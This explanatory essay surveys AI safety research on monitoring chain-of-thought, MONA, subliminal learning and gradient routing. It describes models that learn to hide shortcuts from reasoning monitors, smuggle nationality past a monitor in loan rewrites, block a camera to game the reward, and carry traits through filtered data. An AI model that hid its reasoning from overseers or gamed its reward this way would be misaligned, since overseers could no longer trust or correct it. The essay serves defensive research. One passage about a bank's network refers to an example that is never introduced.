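Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) calls this a boon for safety researchers, who can check the reasoning for problems. The main limitation is that the written reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model is thinking. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, examines whether reading the reasoning helps detect reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the designers would not want. It found that a monitor that reads the reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only actions and outputs. The monitor can be a weaker model than the one it watches.

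Developers who rely on such monitors have a reason not to reward or penalize the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered that reasoning too. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61% during training, while features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

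Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where Google had hidden the reasoning, open discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although the evidence comes from a single small run.

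Such a penalty can backfire. Suppose an honest solution earns 8 points, a shortcut earns 10, and a grader subtracts 4 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

| | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 8 | 8 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 10 | 6 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 10 | 10 |

Without the penalty, the model gains nothing by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning, so a monitor has a good chance of finding it. The developers can then correct the task that rewarded the shortcut and count shortcuts again to see whether the correction worked. With the penalty, the best policy is to take the shortcut and not mention it. A falling count could then mean that the model takes fewer shortcuts or only that it mentions fewer. Developers therefore have good reason to use some signals only for measurement, never for training. Baker and colleagues warn in the title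 of their paper that penalized information can reappear in disguised form.

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect it, however. Baum's analysis shows that rewarding outcomes can still favour motivated reasoning, because training reinforces the reasoning that led to a rewarded action along with the action. Suppose that in half of its attempts a model reasons that a rule applies, follows it and earns 6 points. In the other half it reasons that the case is an exception, breaks the rule and earns 8. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the second kind of reasoning grows from 50% of attempts to 57% after one round and 95% after ten, whether or not the cases really are exceptions.

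Most arguments about such pressures are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Developers could use these measurements to find which part of the reward reinforces the trait, instead of penalizing the trait wherever it appears.

### Keeping later outcomes out of the reward

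Farquhar and colleagues' MONA limits what training can favour at each step. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step i to maximize all the reward from that point on:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

With MONA, the action at step i maximizes only

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

where the approval is the overseer's forecast of the action's later usefulness, not a measure of what actually happens later. In the loan experiment, the process had four stages.

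1. The model rewrites a loan application, with instructions to leave out the applicant's nationality.
2. A monitor reads the new version and subtracts points if it refers to nationality. This serves as the approval.
3. The model sees only the new version and decides whether to grant the loan. It earns a reward if the decision is correct.
4. Training adjusts the rewriting by the monitor's score alone, and the decision by the reward for the decision.

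Ordinary training uses the reward for the decision to adjust the rewriting too. The experiment used data designed so that an applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. The model could therefore gain a lot of reward by getting the nationality past the monitor.

With ordinary training, the model soon scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties averaged less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. With MONA, the penalties were just as low, and the model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality. The researchers therefore could not tell from the penalties which model used nationality. To find out, they changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the answer they counted as correct. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA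 model's score hardly changed.

In the third experiment, after the loan and programming tasks, an agent had to push a box into a hole on a small grid. The game ended when a camera detected a box entering the hole. The agent gained 1 point for each box in the hole and lost 0.01 for each move that didn't put one there. It could score twice by blocking the camera's view with a box, which kept the game going. A 6-move version of the intended plan would score 0.95 points, and a 20-move plan that blocks the camera would score 1.82.

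Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent did not learn to do this. Its approval for each move was based on how valuable that move was to a well-behaved policy. Adding noise to the approval made the agent behave as intended less consistently. But even with a lot of noise, the researchers could choose a planning horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

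A model trained without an incentive to influence later steps may still exploit its reward over several steps. In the loan experiment, the same network rewrites applications and decides on them, so training on the decision also changes parameters that affect the rewriting. Farquhar and colleagues also note that a model might pursue a multi-step exploit because of a character it acquired in other training.

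### When approval is too accurate

A more accurate forecast of what will happen sounds like a better basis for approval, but it can bring the problem back. Suppose the overseer has a perfect simulator and, after each action, runs it to the end of the task with the agent's own policy. The approval is then

approvalᵢ = E[rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T | action i]

and adding rᵢ gives the objective of ordinary reinforcement learning. In the grid, the agent's first move towards blocking the camera would earn approval for two boxes, because the simulator correctly predicts that the agent will score twice. A human overseer would see no reason to push a box in front of the camera, so the same move would earn little approval.

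The incentive can return even if the simulator uses a different policy. Farquhar and colleagues tested a design related to decoupled approval. A frozen model made the loan decision, and the result determined the approval for the rewritten application. The model being trained still learned to let nationality affect the decision, this time by influencing the frozen model. A prediction market could cause the same problem. If traders notice that a rewritten application still reveals nationality, they will correctly forecast a high reward, and an overseer who follows the market will approve the application without knowing why the forecast is high.

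Approval should therefore depend on whether an action looks useful to the overseer, not on its results. If designers do use a simulator, one that leaves out some features of the real world is somewhat safer than a perfect one, because training in it doesn't reward the AI for exploiting those features.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from an overseer that had to learn what to approve. The approval was one classifier's estimate of the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, minus another classifier's estimate of the probability that it belonged to a reward hack. The table compares the best of these agents with the results the MONA researchers released for the same grid.

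| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never blocked the camera to score twice, but it also failed at its task in most games. Heath attributes the failures to too little training. The agent had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can rarely get one box into the hole is unlikely to have discovered how to score with two.

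### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They may first filter out anything the student shouldn't learn. In 2025, Cloud and co-authors showed that the student can still pick up the teacher's traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out any reference to the trait. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoning.

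Shared parameters can explain how numbers carry a preference. Suppose one parameter θ affects both a model's choice of numbers and its liking for owls:

tendency to write certain numbers = 2θ

liking for owls = 5θ

The student starts at θ = 0, and the teacher has θ = 0.1. If the student learns to match the teacher's numbers, its θ rises to 0.1 and its liking for owls rises to 0.5. In a model where θ has no connection with owls, the student would learn nothing about owls from the same numbers.

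Blank and colleagues found something similar in real models, which have billions of parameters. The prompt shifted the teacher's activations mainly in one direction, and the student learned to shift its activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the numbers lost almost all their effect on students. Reversing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its preference. Different models represent owls in different directions, which would explain why the effect is strongest when the teacher and student start as the same model.

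Researchers disagree about what else the effect requires. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by freezing a model and training a small addition to it. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when the researchers tested it with the same standard prompt they had used in training, but in at most 19.9% when they used a different one.

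Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect under looser conditions. It appeared when they trained the whole of a small model, and also between models that had started from different random weights. In their table for the small Pythia models, a run counts as a success if the student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison student. The comparison students were trained on numbers from a model without the trait.

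| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can therefore occur when the teacher and student do not share a model, but it is much larger when they do. A developer can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by taking the teacher from an unrelated model family.

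Scrambling the data is less dependable. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as before, and students from another family, OLMo, acquired 5% to 36%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so it is also hard to know what to test for afterwards.

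Filtering has also failed outside these artificial experiments. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted traits in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts from the training data didn't remove the traits, but keeping them and having a different teacher answer them did. Engels and Nanda conclude that the traits came largely from the teacher. They consider subliminal learning as one of seven explanations, but don't know which features of the data are responsible.

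The unwanted trait can also be a way to earn reward. In *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem so they could often train on one without a reward hack, but the model still learned to hack. One explanation suggested in the discussion is that the reasoning in the chosen attempts mentioned the tests the model had to pass, even when the answers did not exploit them.

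### Confining learning to part of a network

If shared parameters cause these leaks, designers could try to control which parameters learn from which data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this during training, whereas concept erasure edits the activations of a network that has already learned. A gradient is the list of changes to a network's parameters that would most quickly increase its error on an example, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask that depends on the example:

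change in parameter = −(learning rate) × (mask) × (gradient)

A mask of 0 stops a training example from updating a parameter, and a mask of 1 allows the usual update. The model still uses every parameter to compute its output.

The bank could use this to repair its network by adding a second activation, cx, that feeds only into the forecast, and training c, but not b, on the differences between groups. Training would lower c to −2 and leave b at 0. For a member of group B with an income of 5, the forecast would be 5 − 2 = 3, while the loan score would stay at 15.

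Cloud and colleagues first tested the method on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed digits 0–4 to the first half of the 32 numbers and digits 5–9 to the second half, and penalized the network for using more numbers than it needed. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. This decoder could reconstruct 5–9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

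Labels don't have to cover everything the designers want to confine. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single dimension of a language model's activations, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with that dimension without being routed there. They call this absorption, and it helps most when labels are incomplete. In a test on children's stories, they routed those about forests and trees to extra neurons, then deleted the neurons. When only some of these stories were labelled, this was more effective at removing the model's ability to predict such stories than training a new model without the labelled ones.

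They also trained an agent to walk to two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts, using a separate module for each. Deleting the ghost module afterwards steered the agent towards diamonds. This worked even when only 1% of the training data had labels and the agent could observe whether a label was present. Methods that relied on rewarding the right behaviour did worse.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It adds one component that developers keep and another that they discard. When a detector finds unintended behaviour, training blocks the update to the first component and doubles the update to the second, which keeps the total training pressure about the same. Unlike Google's accidental penalty, detection doesn't lower the model's reward, so training doesn't directly reward evading the detector. But the kept component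 can still learn from behaviour that the detector misses. If the detector finds 90% of shortcuts, the other 10% update both components. Absorption may reduce this problem, since the discarded component may already produce the behaviour.

The method can also slow learning. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The model trained with the original form of gradient routing finished with about the same error that a model trained on loosely filtered data had reached 20% of the way through its training. Blocking a gradient at one layer also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, which disrupts what they learn. The paper proposes a variant that blocks only the updates to chosen parameters and lets the gradients pass through.

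Most of these successes depend on deleting part of the network after training. An agent that needs the protected variable for its forecasts has to keep that part, and later layers can read it whenever it is active. Designers could switch that part off each time the agent chooses an action, but the agent's other inputs might still encode the variable.
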